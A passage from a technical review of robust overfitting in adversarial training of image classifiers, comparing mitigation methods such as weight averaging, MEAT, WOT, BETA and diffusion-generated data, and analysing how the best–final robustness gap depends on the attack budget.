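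Temporal ensembling's lead is less clear under AutoAttack. At the best checkpoint it scores 50.59%, ahead of distillation with weight averaging (50.42%) and self-adaptive training (50.21%). At the final checkpoint it scores 49.62%, behind both distillation with weight averaging (49.83%) and self-adaptive training (49.73%). These differences are all below 0.4 points, which is too small to rank the methods.

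### Averaged and perturbed weights

Weight averaging on its own has given uneven results. The method averages the weights from many points in the training run and predicts with the averaged network. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) reports that averaging cut the AutoAttack gap from 5.54 to 0.32 points on a PreActResNet-18, and from 4.99 to 1.13 points on a Wide ResNet. On SVHN, however, averaging gave 40.24% robust accuracy, compared with 45.72% for early stopping.

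Hu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found in *MEAT* that weight averaging narrowed the gap much less. With a Wide ResNet of the same size, it raised robust accuracy at both the best and final checkpoints but reduced the AutoAttack gap only from 3.63 to 2.91 points. They suggested that some weights take abnormal values once the individual checkpoints have overfitted, and that an average still includes those values.

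MEAT therefore replaces the average with a median. From halfway through training, it saves copies of the network and takes the median of each weight across them. If five copies have the values 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.90 for a weight, the outlier more than doubles the mean, to 0.27, but barely changes the median, which is 0.12. A final pass over the training images recalculates the statistics that the network uses to normalise its internal signals.

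Under PGD-20, MEAT reached 60.08% robust accuracy at its best checkpoint and 58.89% at its final checkpoint, a gap of 1.19 points. Adding it to TRADES reduced the gap from 2.29 to 0.13 points. It was less successful on CIFAR-100, where the AutoAttack gap was still 3.22 points.

Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu, Xia and Wang introduced in 2020, changes the training itself. It adds a second attacker that perturbs the network's weights by a limited amount v:

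minimise over θ: maximum over v of (1/N) Σᵢ [ maximum over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ + v), yᵢ) ]

Keeping this loss low requires weights whose neighbours also perform well. Researchers call a region of such weights flat, and several studies have linked flatness to smaller drops in robustness on new images. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, this method reached a robust accuracy under PGD-20 of 58.18% at its best checkpoint and 56.55% at the end of training, a gap of 1.63 points.

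The improvement over ordinary PGD training looks very large in their table, partly because the PGD baseline is weak. It reaches only 48.93% at its best checkpoint under PGD-20, whereas *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* reports 55.06% for early-stopped PGD training with the same kind of network and attack.

### Smaller weight changes late in training

The method in *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory*, called WOT, periodically revises the recent course of training. From epoch 100 it records how the weights change over every 400 batches, which is about one epoch. After four such records, it returns to the starting weights w and adds back each change Δw with its own coefficient:

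new weights = w + α₁Δw₁ + α₂Δw₂ + α₃Δw₃ + α₄Δw₄, with each α between 0 and 1

A coefficient of 1 keeps that stretch of training in full, and 0 discards it. WOT chooses the coefficients by minimising the loss on attacked versions of 1,000 held-out images. A second version, WOT-B, learns separate coefficients for different blocks of the network.

On PreActResNet-18, WOT-B had an AutoAttack accuracy of 48.90% at the selected checkpoint and 48.96% at the end of training, so it lost no measurable robustness. Choosing the coefficients on training images instead of held-out images lowered robust accuracy to 41.02%.

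The coefficients also show how WOT prevents overfitting. Their average drops close to zero late in training, so the weights hardly change. WOT therefore works partly as automatic early stopping. It still has some advantage over ordinary early stopping, but the size of that advantage depends on the baseline. The paper claims an improvement of 1.53 points over an early-stopped accuracy of 47.43%, but its table of best and final checkpoints lists the baseline's best accuracy as 48.02%, which would make the improvement 0.94 points.

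With a Wide ResNet, WOT-B scored 52.23% at the selected checkpoint and 53.89% at the final one, a gap of −1.66 points. Sampling error alone probably doesn't explain a gap this large. The researchers selected the checkpoint using PGD-10 on validation images, and it was not the most robust checkpoint under AutoAttack.

Parameter interpolation limits late changes with a fixed rule. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, combined the weights at the end of each epoch, θₜ, with the interpolated weights from the epoch before:

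θ′ₜ = λ θ′ₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) θₜ, with λ = (t + 1) / (t + 10)

The next epoch starts from the interpolated weights θ′ₜ, whereas in ordinary weight averaging the average is a separate copy that doesn't affect further training. The rule therefore keeps 9/(t + 10) of the movement in epoch t, which is 82% in the first epoch, 13% in epoch 60 and 7% in epoch 120. The effect resembles a lower learning rate late in the run.

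The full method also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, after scaling both to the same length. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it reached a robust accuracy under PGD-20 of 53.74% at its best checkpoint and 52.81% at the end of training, a gap of 0.93 points. PGD training in the same table fell from 50.29% to 45.86%, a gap of 4.43 points.

TRADES reached 53.60% at its best checkpoint, almost the same as the new method, and 50.74% at the end of training. Under this attack, the new method therefore offers hardly any gain over TRADES when both use early stopping, and a gain of about 2 points when neither does.

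The table by Liu and colleagues, from November 2025, is among the most recent to list best and final accuracy for many methods, but it needs careful reading:

- It prints differences without a sign, so the 1.34 next to the clean accuracy of PGD training is actually a rise, from 84.28% to 85.62%.
- One difference for SVHN is 5.01 where the two accuracies give 4.01.
- The PGD-20 accuracies of TRADES on SVHN, 59.50% and 57.04%, are identical to those that Dong and colleagues published for PGD-10 four years earlier, which suggests that Liu and colleagues copied this row instead of running the experiment again.

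*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (June 2026) measures robust overfitting by the train–test robust gap, so its figures don't belong in the same column as best–final gaps.

### A different objective for the attacker

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey et al., 2023) traces robust overfitting to the loss that the attack maximises. In standard adversarial training, the attacker maximises the cross-entropy loss, but a higher loss doesn't always mean a wrong prediction.

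Suppose one perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image gives the correct class a probability of 0.11 and every other class 0.10 or less. The network still answers correctly, with a loss of 2.2. Another gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51, so the network answers incorrectly, but the loss is only 0.7. An attacker that maximises the loss would choose the first perturbation and miss the error.

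Their attack, BETA, maximises the margin by which a wrong class beats the correct one:

maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and over classes j ≠ y of [ f(x + δ)ⱼ − f(x + δ)ᵧ ]

If this margin is positive, the image is misclassified. BETA runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. The network then trains on that perturbation with the usual cross-entropy loss. The attacker and the network therefore optimise different quantities, which is why the title calls the game non-zero-sum.

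Robey and colleagues tested ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 under PGD-40:

| Training method | Best | Final | Best–final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 45.91% | 39.45% | 6.46 points |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 47.76% | 42.92% | 4.84 points |
| BETA, 10 steps | 45.22% | 45.00% | 0.22 points |
| BETA, 20 steps | 49.20% | 48.70% | 0.50 points |

With ten steps, BETA nearly eliminates the gap, but its best checkpoint is less robust than those of PGD and TRADES. With twenty steps, it is more robust than both methods at the best and final checkpoints. However, BETA searches separately for each of the nine wrong classes on CIFAR-10, so twenty steps take about 180 gradient computations per image, compared with ten for the PGD baseline. The table doesn't show how the baselines would do with similar computation.

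Robey and colleagues concluded that robust overfitting is an artefact of the wrong attack objective, and in 2025 *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* repeated the claim that BETA eliminates it. BETA's small gaps support changing the objective as one effective remedy, but they don't establish that the usual objective is the sole cause, because temporal ensembling and large datasets also bring the gap close to zero with a conventional attack loss.

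### Large generated datasets

More training data can both reduce the gap and raise robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues generated up to 50 million additional images with a diffusion model, which makes images by removing random noise step by step. They used a model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images, so they added no outside photographs.

They kept the amount of training constant. Each epoch used 50,000 images whatever the size of the generated dataset, for example 15,000 original and 35,000 generated ones. All the runs in this table lasted 400 epochs, and the accuracies are for PGD-40:

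| Generated images | Epoch of selected checkpoint | Best | Final | Best–final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 55.66% | 46.47% | 9.19 points |
| 50,000 | 171 | 56.96% | 50.02% | 6.94 points |
| 100,000 | 274 | 59.85% | 54.95% | 4.90 points |
| 200,000 | 365 | 61.69% | 60.32% | 1.37 points |
| 500,000 | 395 | 63.85% | 63.69% | 0.16 points |
| 50 million | 395 | 65.35% | 65.23% | 0.12 points |

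With half a million generated images, the gap is already too small to distinguish from zero. Best accuracy rises by about 8 points and final accuracy by about 17, so the gap shrinks entirely because the final model is more robust. Larger datasets are also harder to memorise, so training accuracy falls as the dataset grows, while test accuracy rises.

The setup already included TRADES, weight averaging and mild label smoothing, but the gap without generated data was still 9.19 points. These three measures together therefore don't reliably prevent robust overfitting.

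The quality of the generated images matters as well as the number. Training with a million images generated in 5 denoising steps gave an AutoAttack accuracy of 57.78%, compared with 63.35% for 20 steps. When Wang and colleagues trained with a million generated images, none of the five data augmentation schemes they tried, including Cutout, beat ordinary cropping and flipping.

### Changes in ranking between the best and final columns

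A ranking of methods can depend on which checkpoint one compares. MART is a training method similar to TRADES that puts more emphasis on images the network misclassifies. SEAT averages weights from different stages of training. Hu and colleagues report these results under PGD-20 for Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Best | Final | Best–final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 48.93% | 44.42% | 4.51 points |
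| TRADES | 55.48% | 53.19% | 2.29 points |
| MART | 56.24% | 51.78% | 4.46 points |
| SEAT | 59.25% | 51.95% | 7.30 points |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 58.18% | 56.55% | 1.63 points |
| MEAT | 60.08% | 58.89% | 1.19 points |

MART beats TRADES by 0.76 points at the best checkpoint and loses by 1.41 points at the final one. For any two methods A and B with gaps G_A and G_B:

Final_A − Final_B = (Best_A − Best_B) − (G_A − G_B)

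A method that leads at the best checkpoint falls behind at the final one if its gap exceeds the other method's by more than its lead. MART leads TRADES by 0.76 points at the best checkpoint, but its gap is 2.17 points larger, so TRADES is ahead at the final checkpoint.

The same reversal appears in two other papers. Under PGD-40, Robey and colleagues found MART ahead of TRADES by 0.65 points at the best checkpoint and behind by 1.37 at the end. Under PGD-20, Liu and colleagues found it ahead by 0.10 and behind by 2.11. TRADES has the more robust final model in all three comparisons. MART's advantage at the best checkpoint is always less than a point and could be due to chance in at least one comparison.

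SEAT has the largest gap in the table, so a ranking by gap would put it last, even though it is 10.3 points more robust than PGD training at the best checkpoint and 7.5 points more robust at the final one. With early stopping, SEAT is also preferable to adversarial weight perturbation, which has a much smaller gap but a best accuracy about a point lower.

Hu and colleagues attributed SEAT's large gap to its emphasis on recent checkpoints, which have overfitted the most. They described plain weight averaging, in contrast, as weighting every checkpoint equally. This explanation is uncertain because their formula for plain weight averaging also favours recent checkpoints.

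Larger networks can likewise be highly robust and have a large gap. Rice and colleagues trained Wide ResNets of many widths and found a substantial gap at every width. The wider networks were still generally more robust, and their best robust error kept falling as width increased.

A method with a small gap can also have a low peak. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives the same answer for every CIFAR-10 image has a robust accuracy of 10% at every checkpoint, so its gap is zero. RAT, which adds random noise to the weights during training, is a less extreme example. In the AutoAttack results of Liu and colleagues, its robust accuracy falls only from 45.20% to 44.30%, about a fifth of the drop for PGD training. But early-stopped PGD training reaches 46.33%, so a developer who can select a checkpoint would get a more robust model from PGD training.

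### The practical value of a small gap

A method with a small gap lets a developer use the final model without holding out a validation set or attacking every checkpoint. The developer can also train for many epochs with less risk of losing robust accuracy.

Early stopping provides much of the same protection with little loss of accuracy. In the experiment with 1,000 held-out images, the checkpoint selected on validation data scored only 0.2 points below the best test checkpoint. A fair test of a new method therefore compares its final model with the baseline's best checkpoint. The last column shows this comparison within each paper. The baseline is PGD training, except for generated data, where it is TRADES without generated images.

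| Method | Attack | Baseline, best | New method, final | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | PGD-10 | 53.3% | 51.2% | −2.1 points |
| BETA, 10 steps | PGD-40 | 45.91% | 45.00% | −0.91 points |
| WOT-B, PreActResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 48.02% | 48.96% | +0.94 points |
| Distillation with weight averaging | PGD-10 | 52.64% | 53.80% | +1.16 points |
| Temporal ensembling | PGD-10 | 52.64% | 54.83% | +2.19 points |
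| Parameter interpolation with output penalty | PGD-20 | 50.29% | 52.81% | +2.52 points |
| 500,000 generated images | PGD-40 | 55.66% | 63.69% | +8.03 points |

The differences between rows are only a rough guide, because the papers use different networks, attacks and training settings. Even for the same baseline, PGD training with a ResNet-18, Dong and colleagues report a gap of 7.72 points under PGD-10, while Liu and colleagues report 4.43 points under PGD-20. Liu and colleagues also trained for 120 epochs instead of 200 and used a weight penalty seven times as strong.

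Most of these gains are much smaller than the reductions in the gap. For example, temporal ensembling reduces the gap by 6.76 points, but its final model is only 2.19 points more robust than the early-stopped PGD model. Comparing only the two methods' final models would show an improvement of 9.91 points.

One drawback of early stopping that a method with a small gap can avoid is lower clean accuracy, which often keeps rising after robust accuracy has peaked. In the PreActResNet-18 runs of the WOT paper, the best PGD checkpoint had a clean accuracy of 81.33%, compared with 84.40% for the final one, so early stopping lowered clean accuracy by about 3 points. The final model with weight averaging was better than the early-stopped model on both measures, with a clean accuracy of 85.23% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 48.61%, compared with 48.02% AutoAttack accuracy for the early-stopped model.

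Early stopping also can't turn longer training into more robustness. Hu and colleagues object that stopping too early prevents a model from learning everything it could. The strongest evidence for this is from Wang and colleagues' runs with 20 million generated images, where final accuracy under PGD-40 rose from 64.80% after 400 epochs to 68.39% after 2,400 while the gap stayed close to zero. Without generated data, as noted earlier, a longer run made both the best and final checkpoints less robust.

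## Measuring the gap across training budgets

Nearly all the gaps in the previous sections come from models trained at 8/255 in ℓ∞. To see how the gap depends on the budget, researchers run a budget sweep, repeating the same training run at several budgets. In the published sweeps, the gap is consistently close to zero at small budgets and reaches several points at 8/255. Few measurements exist above 8/255, and whether overfitting eases there depends on whether one measures the points lost or the share of robustness lost.

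### The design of a sweep

In a matched sweep, each model faces the same budget in testing as in training. Write θ_best(ε) and θ_final(ε) for the two checkpoints of the run trained at budget ε, and R(θ; ε) for robust accuracy at test budget ε. The gap is then:

G(ε) = R(θ_best(ε); ε) − R(θ_final(ε); ε)

Testing each model at its own training budget shows whether it keeps the robustness it was trained for. If every model were tested at 8/255 instead, a model trained at 2/255 would do badly at every epoch, and its gap would be hard to interpret.

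A matched sweep can't separate two effects of a larger budget, which makes the training images harder and the test attack stronger. Lee and Chung instead held training fixed by testing the best and last checkpoints of the same run at many test budgets.

The network, images, learning rate schedule and number of epochs should stay the same throughout a sweep, but the attack has to change with the budget. Ten steps of 2/255 can move a pixel value by at most 20/255. That covers the whole allowed range at a budget of 8/255 (16/255 wide) but not at 12/255 (24/255 wide). If the step size and number of steps are fixed, the attack therefore searches less thoroughly at large budgets. Wei and colleagues set the step to a quarter of the budget, so ten steps always cover 2.5 times the budget. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) keeps the step at 2/255 and increases the number of steps in proportion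 to the budget, which gives the same coverage.

A budget of zero, which is ordinary training, is a useful control. The gap is then a difference in clean accuracy and should be close to zero, apart from the upward bias from picking the best of many epochs.

These sweeps all use multi-step training attacks. A model trained with single-step attacks can lose most or all of its robustness at a large budget. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, reports this for two methods at 16/255.

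### Budgets up to 10/255

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) ran the most extensive of these sweeps in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*. They trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 (all in 255ths) and tested each model at its own budget. They saw no robust overfitting at small budgets, but robust test accuracy clearly declined after its peak at large ones.

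They repeated the ℓ∞ sweep, without the 6/255 run, on CIFAR-100, on SVHN and with a Wide ResNet. They also ran an ℓ2 sweep on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 0, 16/255, 32/255, 64/255, 128/255 and 160/255. The pattern was the same in every sweep.

Yu and colleagues published the sweeps only as curves, but they give exact accuracies for one budget in each norm. For the PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20, robust accuracy fell from a best of 52.29% to a final 44.43% at 8/255 in ℓ∞, a gap of 7.86 points. At 128/255 in ℓ2, it fell from 69.27% to 65.86%, a gap of 3.41 points. The standard deviations over five runs were below 0.6 points.

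Dong and colleagues also found no robust overfitting at small budgets with either PGD training or TRADES, so the pattern doesn't depend on the loss used in PGD training.

Wei and colleagues trained at 2, 4, 6 and 8/255 and found that overfitting became more severe as the budget grew. They describe overfitting at 2/255 as less pronounced, while the other two groups saw none at small budgets. A gap of a point or less would fit all three descriptions, because a gap that small is hard to see on a plotted curve. The upward bias of the best checkpoint could also account for much of it. None of the three sweeps shows exactly at what budget overfitting begins.

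A matched sweep can also compare mitigation methods. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) proposes training against worst-case shifts in the data distribution. Its method had the smallest best–final gap of the methods compared on CIFAR-10 at several matched budgets. The paper also trains models at 10/255 and 12/255 and tests them at 8/255. These results measure robustness to weaker attacks than those used in training, so they don't belong on the same curve as the matched results.

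### Budgets above 8/255

Wei and colleagues also trained at 12/255 and 16/255 on CIFAR-10. The last two columns follow from their accuracies:

| Training budget | Best | Final | Best–final gap | Gap as a share of best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8% | 42.5% | 5.3 points | 11.1% |
| 12/255 | 38.7% | 34.1% | 4.6 points | 11.9% |
| 16/255 | 31.3% | 28.1% | 3.2 points | 10.2% |

The paper doesn't state the test budget for these results, but it probably equals the training budget. Best accuracy falls by 16.5 points from the first row to the last, as expected if the test became harder. At a fixed test budget of 8/255, training at a somewhat larger budget can even help. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, a run with weight averaging that switched to 12/255 partway through training reached over 57% accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255, but switching to 16/255 reduced robustness.

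The attack isn't stated either, but the accuracies at 8/255 are close to published AutoAttack results. Yu and colleagues measured 47.99% at the best checkpoint and 42.08% at the last, and Dong and colleagues measured 47.74% and 41.84%. PGD attacks with 10 or 20 steps gave best-checkpoint accuracies above 52% on the same models. The results in the table therefore probably come from AutoAttack or a similarly strong attack, and they aren't directly comparable with PGD gaps at smaller budgets.

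Wei and colleagues conclude that very large budgets reduce robust overfitting. The absolute gap does shrink as the budget grows. Out of 10,000 test images, the final model robustly classifies 530 fewer than the best model at 8/255, 460 fewer at 12/255, and 320 fewer at 16/255. But the best model at 16/255 also classifies far fewer images robustly, and at all three budgets the final model loses roughly a tenth of the best model's robust accuracy.

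The table gives one value per budget with no error bars, so small differences are weak evidence. If the paired standard error is about 0.36 points, as in the PGD runs of Lee and Chung, the difference between two gaps has a standard error of about 0.5 points. The gaps at 8/255 and 12/255 are then too close to rank, but the drop from 5.3 to 3.2 points is about four standard errors. The shares in the last column have standard errors of around one percentage point and are indistinguishable from one another.

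Variation between training runs adds to this uncertainty. Dong and colleagues repeated PGD training three times at 8/255 and measured a gap of 7.71 points under PGD-10, with a standard deviation of 0.11. This variation is small, but three runs at one budget can't establish how much the gap varies at 16/255.

Training length could also affect the result. If the network fits its training images more slowly at 16/255, a 200-epoch schedule leaves less time for overfitting. Robust accuracy on the training images would help check this, but Wei and colleagues plot it only for budgets up to 8/255.

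They cite *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* as earlier evidence that very large budgets reduce overfitting. That paper trained models at 8/255 until the learning rate cut, continued at 8, 10, 12 or 16/255, and tested every model at 8/255. Its results support strengthening the attack late in training to preserve robustness at 8/255, but they don't show how much robustness a model trained at 16/255 throughout would lose at 16/255.

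When the training budget is large enough, the absolute gap has to shrink because training stops working, so a small gap would not be a sign of success. Dong and colleagues found that adversarial training at 32/255 could no longer reach 100% robust accuracy even on the training images. At 64/255, PGD training failed to converge, and TRADES reached only about 50% accuracy on the training images.

It is unclear where the absolute gap is largest. Yu and colleagues still saw clear overfitting at 10/255, and the results at 12/255 and 16/255 come from single runs. Locating the maximum would require testing more budgets between 6/255 and 16/255, with several seeds at each.

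### Absolute and relative gaps

The relative gap divides the best–final gap by the robust accuracy of the best checkpoint:

G_rel = [R(θ_best) − R(θ_final)] / R(θ_best)

The relative gap is the net share of the best model's robust accuracy that the final model has lost. Below 8/255, the absolute and relative gaps lead to the same conclusion. Best robust accuracy falls as the budget grows, so if the absolute gap rises, the relative gap rises faster. The two can disagree at larger budgets, where the absolute gap and the best accuracy both fall.

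Absolute and relative gaps can also lead to different comparisons between datasets. For a PreActResNet-18 at 8/255 under PGD-20, Yu and colleagues measured nearly equal absolute gaps of 7.86 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.62 points on CIFAR-100. But best robust accuracy was 52.29% on CIFAR-10 and 28.01% on CIFAR-100, so the relative gaps are 15% and 27%.

The absolute gap is better for comparing methods at one budget on one dataset. It converts to a number of images, and its standard error is easy to calculate. The relative gap is more useful when best accuracies differ widely, as they do across a sweep of budgets. However, the relative gap becomes unstable when the best accuracy is very low, since a fall from 4% to 3% is a relative gap of 25% but an absolute gap of one percentage point.

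The relative gap also depends on the denominator. Dividing the three gaps of Wei and colleagues by the best checkpoint's robust error, instead of its robust accuracy, gives percentage increases in robust error of 10.2%, 7.5% and 4.7%. By this measure, overfitting falls by more than half between 8/255 and 16/255, while the share of robust accuracy lost hardly changes. Anyone who reports a relative gap should state the denominator and give the best and final robust accuracies.

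### Different norms and datasets

Rice and colleagues measured robust overfitting on four datasets and in two norms. This table converts their robust errors to accuracies and adds the relative gap:

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Best | Final | Best–final gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 points | 11% |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% | 1.2 points | 2% |
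| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 points | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 points | 4% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 points | 24% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 5.7 points | 13% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 points | 61% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, printed as 76/255 | 37.0% | 5.2% | 31.8 points | 86% |

These rows use two different norms, so they can't be treated as a single sweep. Yu and colleagues found that overfitting gets worse as the budget grows within each norm. Plotting the two CIFAR-10 rows on one axis would make the gap appear to fall, from 8.2 points at a budget of 8 to 2.7 points at a budget of 128, because the axis would combine two different measures of distance.

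Rice and colleagues also used different networks for those two rows, a Wide ResNet for ℓ∞ and a PreActResNet-18 for ℓ2. The network doesn't explain the difference, because Yu and colleagues measured gaps of 7.86 points for ℓ∞ and 3.41 points for ℓ2 with the same PreActResNet-18. But it can still change the size of a gap considerably. When Yu and colleagues switched to a Wide ResNet, the ℓ∞ gap rose to 8.20 points, while the ℓ2 gap fell by more than half to 1.58 points.

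Even within one norm, the same budget may not be comparable across datasets. A change of 4/255 to every value has an ℓ2 length of about 0.87 on a CIFAR-10 image and about 6.1 on a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet photograph, which has 49 times as many values. The datasets also differ in number of classes, difficulty and the learning rates used in training, so one can't attribute the larger ImageNet gaps to the budget.

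The ImageNet rows also come from a different procedure, in which Rice and colleagues further trained robust ResNet-50 models that another group had released. The ℓ2 model had already been trained for at least 110 epochs, but the logs for the ℓ∞ model were missing, so the length of its earlier training is unknown. Further training first reduced the ℓ∞ model's robust error from 66.4% to 62.7%, then raised it to an average of 85.5% over the last five epochs. The standard deviation over those epochs was 8.87 points, so the gap of 22.8 points is much less precise than the CIFAR-10 gaps.

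The budget for the ImageNet ℓ2 row is also uncertain. The paper gives it as 76/255 in its tables, 128/255 in the main text and 3 in the description of the attack. The value of 3 is the most plausible, because the attack takes seven steps of length 0.5 and a budget of 76/255, or about 0.3, would be smaller than a single step. Since 3 equals 765/255, the 76/255 in the tables may be missing its last digit.

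### The train–test robust gap across budgets

The gap between robust performance on training and test images also grows with the budget, as Wang, Liu and Gao (2024) found in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*. They trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet at ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 8/255, and the gap was already large at 2/255.

At 2/255, the best–final gap is small or absent, so using the train–test gap to decide where robust overfitting begins would probably lead to too small a budget.

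The two gaps also develop differently during a run. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, Wang, Liu and Gao found that the train–test gap grew throughout training, including the first 100 epochs, when robust test accuracy was still rising. Robust test accuracy then fell after the first learning rate cut, jumped slightly at the second cut and levelled off.

Their results stop at 8/255, and the trend can't continue indefinitely. Once the budget is too large for the network to fit its training images, robust accuracy on those images falls, which limits the train–test gap.

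### A checklist for a budget sweep

- Keep to one dataset, one norm and one network per curve. Include a budget of zero, the standard budget and several values on either side of it.
- Train a separate model at each budget from the start, with at least three seeds. Changing the budget partway through a run is a different experiment.
- Scale the step size or the number of steps with the budget, and check that a longer attack gives nearly the same accuracy.
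- Select each best checkpoint on validation images attacked at that model's own training budget.
- Test the best and final checkpoints at that same budget, and state the test budget and attack beside the results. Put results at any other test budget in a separate table.
- Record robust accuracy on the training images. If it is still rising at the end, extend the schedule at every budget; if it never gets far above chance, treat the run as a training failure.
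- Report the best and final accuracies, the epoch of the best checkpoint, and both the absolute and relative gaps, with their variation between seeds.

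## Why the gap depends on the training budget

The published budget sweeps found little or no robust overfitting at small budgets, a gap of several points at 8/255, and a smaller absolute gap at 12/255 and 16/255. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* includes a sweep from 0 to 20/255, separate from its runs that change the budget partway through training. Overfitting in that sweep was worst at about 10/255, but the exact peak is uncertain because the description of the sweep doesn't give the test budget.

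Researchers have proposed several explanations for this pattern. In all of them, the network fits its attacked training images late in training in ways that don't carry over to new ones. They differ on which images or features are responsible and on why a larger budget makes the problem worse.

### Memorised labels

Dong and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to models memorising overconfident one-hot labels. At a budget of 1/255 or 2/255, a fully confident label is reasonable for almost every image. At 8/255, the attacker can move some images so close to another class that a less confident label would be more accurate, and the number of such images grows with the budget.

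Their first piece of evidence is the absence of robust overfitting at small budgets. For the second, they trained two networks from different random seeds and ranked all the training images by difficulty, measured as loss under attack. Kendall's rank coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.85, meaning the two rankings put roughly 92% of image pairs in the same order. Two different architectures gave a similar result, so difficulty depends largely on the image rather than on the training run.

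Networks also have enough capacity to memorise wrong labels. When Dong and colleagues replaced all the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, TRADES still reached nearly 100% accuracy on the attacked training images, although plain PGD training failed to converge.

None of this shows that memorised labels cause the decline. Every explanation in this section predicts little overfitting at small budgets, and some images would be consistently hard even if fitting them did no harm. The success of softer targets such as temporal ensembling is better evidence, but those targets restrain the network on all images, not only the ambiguous ones. Above 8/255, labels should become even less suitable, so the explanation can account for a shrinking gap only by also assuming that the network becomes less able to memorise them.

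### Small-loss examples

Yu and colleagues removed some of the training images to test which ones contribute to overfitting. They had noticed that most training images have small losses at small budgets, while large budgets produce a mixture of small and large losses. The large-loss images seemed a likely cause because they are common only where overfitting occurs. The small-loss images could also be a cause, because a strong attack should have made them difficult but had not.

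They trained PreActResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 8/255. In some runs they removed small-loss images from the start. In others they removed large-loss images, but only from about epoch 100, since removing them earlier could have made training unstable. The network still overfitted clearly when they removed the large-loss images, but not when they removed the small-loss images. They found the same on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with a Wide ResNet, and with an ℓ2 budget.

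This seems to contradict Dong and colleagues, who blame hard images. Part of the conflict comes from what counts as a small loss. Yu and colleagues' mitigation method, MLCAT, sets the small-loss threshold for CIFAR-10 at 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.22 for the correct class. Random guessing gives a probability of 0.1 and a loss of 2.3. An image that the network barely recognises can therefore count as a small-loss example.

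An image's loss also changes during training, so an image that is hard at epoch 90 can have a small loss at epoch 150. Yu and colleagues separated the images whose loss was already small before the learning rate cut from those whose loss became small afterwards, and found that the second group was mainly responsible for the overfitting. Many of these could be the images that, according to Dong and colleagues, the network memorises late in training.

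Yu and colleagues note that MLCAT becomes the removal experiment if it sets the loss of small-loss images to zero. This suggests that they removed images batch by batch, according to each image's current loss. If so, the network stops training on an image whenever its loss falls below the threshold, and can hardly memorise anything. Removing small-loss images would then prevent overfitting whichever images caused it, so the result for large-loss images is more informative. Overfitting continued without them, which means the network can overfit without fitting the images that are still hardest after the cut.

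### Features that stop generalising

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting from the Feature Generalization Perspective*, treated each small-loss image and its perturbation as separate factors. They trained a PreActResNet-18 normally up to epoch 100 and then continued in three ways:

- The baseline run kept all the images and perturbations.
- Another run removed the small-loss images altogether, with a threshold of 1.7.
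- The last run kept the small-loss images but removed their perturbations, so the network trained on clean versions of them.

Removing the images greatly reduced overfitting, but removing only the perturbations left it severe, so the researchers inferred that the images themselves cause it. Since ordinary training on the same images does not cause this overfitting, they proposed that adversarial perturbations make the features in those images generalise less well.

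To test this, they added an extra perturbation to the training images between epochs 50 and 100, before applying the usual attack. Robust test accuracy fell as the budget for this perturbation increased. When they raised that budget steadily over the 50 epochs, robust test accuracy declined gradually, much as it does in robust overfitting.

They describe a feedback loop that starts when a network is more robust on some training images than on test images. The attack adapts to the network, so on these training images it has to disturb features that would have been useful. The network then learns features that generalise less well, its test robustness falls, and the difference in robustness between training and test images widens. Raising the budget at first makes the perturbations more harmful, but at very large budgets the network can't become very robust even on its training images, so the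 difference that drives the loop stays small.

Ordinary training on clean images gives a network almost no robustness, so replacing many attacked images with clean ones could also explain the result of the run without perturbations. The extra perturbations show that altering the training images can produce a curve like that of robust overfitting, but robust accuracy in a standard run may decline for a different reason.

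### Hard training images

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, avoided the problem of changing losses by giving each image a fixed difficulty. They averaged its loss under attack over all training epochs and compared it with the averages of the other images:

d(x) = P[average loss of x > average loss of x̃] + ½ P[the two are equal]

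Here x̃ is an image drawn at random from the training set. A value near 1 means x is among the hardest images, and a value near 0 means it is among the easiest. (The paper's example pictures show the values reversed.) The hardest images include unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled ones.

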